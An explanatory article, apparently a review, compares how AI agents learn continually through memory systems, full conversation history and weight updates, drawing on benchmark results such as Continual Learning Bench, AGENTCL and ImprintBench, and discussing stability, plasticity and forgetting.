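Suppose an agent has noted that electronics prices are stored in `prc`, in cents, and this was true for 20 questions. After the migration, the old query still runs and returns a plausible but outdated number. The same problem occurred with the renamed calendar field, where the old request went through without an error. Asawa and colleagues report that models often kept early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

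### Full history against organised memory

The simplest system on the benchmark keeps the whole conversation in the context window. The notepad version has the model rewrite a set of notes at each turn. Mem0 extracts individual memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. The table shows the gains for six of the twelve systems. The averages are as published, and the figures for each task follow from the published totals:

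| Task and number of problems | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum (90) | 24% | 35% | 23% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (19) | 23% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Disease studies (20) | 7% | −13% | 16% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
| Database (40) | 25% | 44% | 11% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
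| Poker (120) | 3% | 7% | −25% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Sales forecasts (12) | 71% | 65% | 75% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
| Average gain | 25.4% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 20.1% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Cost of a full run | $30.4 | $38.6 | $31.5 | $18.4 | $18.3 | $62.8 |

Keeping the full history with Sonnet 4.6 gave the highest average gain, while ACE cost the most and gained little. Mem0 gained as much as the full history with the same model and at the same cost, so Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained slightly more than the full history, 9.4% against 6.2%. The results show that organising experience into notes doesn't guarantee that a model learns more from it.

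Much of the best system's average gain comes from one task, forecasting furniture sales. Each year the agent sees one store's sales for the past year and must forecast demand at all three stores. Its working folder carries over, so it can save old data and even a fitted statistical model. Without this task, the system's average gain falls from 25% to 16%.

On the spectrum task, agents must report every transmitter in a radio band, including those that have gone silent since an earlier scan. They need to remember a list of frequencies more than a lesson about how to do the task. ACE did no better with its playbook than without it, perhaps because the playbook never kept the list.

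The notepad reduced Sonnet 4.6's poker winnings over 120 hands from 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) without memory to 115. Each opponent follows fixed rules, but the opponent changes several times during the sequence. A note that the opponent never folds is useful for the first 20 hands but harmful against a later opponent who folds too often.

### Stability and plasticity

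A system can learn quickly within one stage of a task and lose everything it learned when the next begins. Asawa and colleagues therefore split the gain into two parts. *Stability* is the gain on the first problem of each new stage, when the system has only experience from earlier stages. *Plasticity* is the gain on the remaining problems, when it has also had feedback from the current stage. They weight each part by its share of the problems, so the two add up to the total gain.

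In the database task, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability. Suppose a system averages 0.2 without history, so it has 0.8 left to gain. Its history adds nothing on question 1, 0.4 on question 21, and 0.35 on average over the other 38. Then

- stability = 2/40 × 0.2/0.8 = 1.25%
- plasticity = 38/40 × 0.35/0.8 = 41.6%

and the total gain is about 43%. Since no history exists at question 1, stability here depends entirely on question 21. A low figure is weak evidence of forgetting.

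The published figures don't always fit the formula. Asawa and colleagues report a stability of 13.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the spectrum task, but only 3 of the 90 scans start a new stage, so the maximum under the formula is about 4%. They may have left out the weighting in that comparison.

Across the tasks, the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest stability, while full history and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability. Their gains came from repeated exposure to the same stage, and little carried over to the next.

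Learning can fail even when the information is available. In the sales task, for example, an agent decided that it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it predicted about 228 a year for the next five years. When the next feedback was slightly worse, it predicted 321 for the first year and growth of about 16% a year after that, discarding its long-run view of demand for the second time in a row.

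In the disease task, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of studies that measured different things. The fifteenth study lacked data on family history and cognitive tests, which the agent had seen in earlier studies. So the agent decided that 28 of the groups didn't apply and gave them all the same estimate, never using the relevant evidence from those earlier studies.

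### Newer models

The June results cover models from early 2026. In late November, the leaderboard kept by Asawa and colleagues still listed the same twelve systems, with slightly revised figures. Sonnet 4.6 with full history and Claude Code were tied at 24.1%, and ACE had 7.7%. There is no human result for comparison, so it is hard to say whether a gain of 25% is poor or close to the practical maximum.

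*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer models on 120 professional tasks with five levels each. An agent has to pass one level to reach the next. Later levels are new assignments that build on what the agent learned earlier, such as a client's preferences or how to use a tool. All the models had frozen weights but kept notes and other saved state between tasks. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks.

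Those scores combine learning with ability. Feedback and a second submission raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 points, but that gain includes the benefit of a second try. Isolating the learning would require a run with the saved state wiped.

Results are clearer, and worse, for slightly older models playing a board game repeatedly. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, AI systems play the same part of the game 10 or 30 times and are encouraged to take notes and learn from mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved very little, and all scored far below an expert human's 20 out of 21. Epoch AI has since tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but by September 2026 it had stopped publishing how scores change between playthroughs, so the newer scores don't measure how much the models learned during play.

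### When tasks share parts

Memory's usefulness also depends on whether later tasks can draw on earlier work. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) compares two kinds of task sequence. In a *compositional* sequence, the solution to an early task becomes part of a later one, as when a program reuses a function. A *naive* sequence doesn't guarantee this reuse.

The compositional sequences separated good memory designs from bad ones much better than the naive sequences did. Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page of collected scores, lists 44.8% for an agent without memory on the compositional coding tasks, 62.5% for the memory method ExpRAG, and 66.7% for Shu and colleagues' own method, MemProbe. On a naive sequence, the agent without memory again scored 44.8%, and the memory method AWM scored 44.5%.

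Memory can also lower an agent's score when the tasks have little in common. Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream* lists scores of 64.4% for the agent without memory, 58.9% for ExpRAG and 59.3% for another memory method on a naive sequence of simulated science experiments. MemProbe, which filters out unreliable experiences, scored 66.7%.

These results are more favourable to organised memory than those of Asawa and colleagues. The two benchmarks are compatible, since a reusable function is easier to store and recognise than the hidden structure of a set of disease studies. But their different results make it risky to rank memory systems from one kind of task. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) found that a minimal retrieval system called BRIDGE did as well as complex memory systems on standard memory benchmarks. On harder tests, BRIDGE was better at finding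 patterns in past examples, while a system called LangMem was better at applying rules.

Useful skills can interfere with one another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired code from several recurring families of tasks over 12 rounds. The researchers kept the skills fixed and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. This change alone determined whether a skill that helped one family improved or harmed overall performance.

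*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests training as well as retrieval. Its questions cover recent news, changes to open-source software and a particular user's history. Some test whether a system can state a new fact. Others require it to replace old information, combine the new fact with older knowledge, use the fact when the question doesn't mention it directly, or recognise when it lacks the answer.

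For example, a system could learn that a software function has a new name and still write the old name when someone asks for a complete program. The study found common failures in both retrieval-based and training-based methods, so changing the weights doesn't by itself ensure that a model uses the information it has stored.

### Comparing weight updates with context

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study from July, put both approaches through the same sequences. It tested eight methods, most of them on Qwen3-8B:

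- GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE edits its playbook.
- Ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO change the model's weights.
- Cartridges trains a small add-on that stands in for a long text, and In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

The first sequence was tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE's gain faded similarly. A playbook can thus show something like catastrophic forgetting even though no weights change, because instructions for biology replace or distract from those for finance. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

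In the second sequence, the facts changed. The researchers compared four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and took 500 facts that changed between each copy and the next. They also tested facts that had stayed the same. SDFT did badly here because it pulled the model towards its own earlier answers, which helps only when old knowledge is still right. Its score on unchanged facts, measured from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

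GEPA adopted the new facts best, but it scored only 0.24 on them, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO avoided this trade-off but made smaller gains, averaging 1.6 points above the starting model, so a method that protects old knowledge well can still be a poor choice when facts change.

The third sequence used company filings from 2015 to 2020 to predict whether a share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT's accuracy on later years climbed to about 62%, while GRPO and the two prompt methods got worse. A noisy reward can mislead GRPO, since a share price may rise for reasons unrelated to the filing. The 62% is also uncertain because only 2020 remained as a later year after training on 2019, and one unusual year could account for much of the improvement.

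In the last test, agents carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. On three-step chains, ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40.0%. These figures don't show which approach is better, because the models differ and the smaller one learned from a stronger agent's successful runs. On ten-step chains, every version's success rate fell towards zero.

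The study concludes that prompt methods alone are not enough in most of these settings. None of the eight methods kept the full history in context or looked up relevant text when a question arrived, so the conclusion does not cover those approaches. For a changed Wikipedia fact, looking up the current article is the obvious approach. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, a frozen model with the right article in its context did slightly better than SDFT.

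The weight-updating methods also differ from the versions in earlier experiments. The SDFT teacher here is the model from the previous stage. The study describes SDPO as training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so its results provide little evidence about Hübotter and colleagues' token-by-token method. All the sequences ran in a single order, and most used one small model with its extended reasoning switched off.

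### Do the weights have to change?

Some researchers treat the files around a frozen model as a full alternative to training. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that keeps all its knowledge in a folder of notes and scripts. When it moved to a new stage of a game, it tended to keep the rule it had learned and discard the script used to establish it. *Continual Learning Exam* likewise counts a change in saved state as learning, whether or not the weights change. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that a written memory could replace TTT-Discover's weight updates at lower cost on the problems they tried.

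A note about one customer's database is easy to check and to move to a newer model, and it does not affect what the model knows about unrelated subjects such as chemistry. As context windows grow, a system can also keep more raw experience and rely less on a summary that might omit something important.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) takes the opposite view. It calls stored notes the fast half of learning and argues that they need a slow half, which turns repeated experience into lasting knowledge. In the same way, someone who has worked with a database for a year no longer consults notes to find the price column. Yuksekgonul and colleagues make a related point about search when they compare a frozen model to a guessing student.

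Supporters of consolidation can point out that a system that keeps everything has more to reread or search for each new question as its experience grows. The agent in the disease task also shows that having evidence available is not enough. Some skills may be hard to write down, too. Frontier models did not get better at a board game despite having many notes about it, although that doesn't prove that weight updates would have worked. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* itself acknowledges that training methods only reduce forgetting, and that choosing which experiences to train on is still an open problem.

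Continual Learning Bench shows that a frozen model can improve from experience, which rules out the strongest version of the case for weights. Sonnet 4.6 captured a quarter of the available improvement without any training. However, the best system kept its experience in one long conversation, so clearing that conversation would erase the gain. Loading a saved transcript into a new session could preserve the gain, but the model would have to read the transcript again. The sequences also have at most 120 problems, far fewer than an agent would meet in years of work.

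The July study and ImprintBench are evidence against simple versions of both views. Better instructions didn't reliably carry old skills forward, and neither did some kinds of training. The right method depended on whether the model needed to keep old knowledge or replace it.

Neither approach has yet been tested against the other's strongest method on equal terms. Asawa and colleagues tested no system that updates its weights, and the July study left out full history and retrieval. A direct comparison could use the database task with three copies of one open model. One copy would train on the task's first 20 questions, another would keep the transcript, and a third would retrieve from it. The researchers would then start new sessions before and after the migration, give every copy the same number of queries, and count the compute used for both training and rereading.
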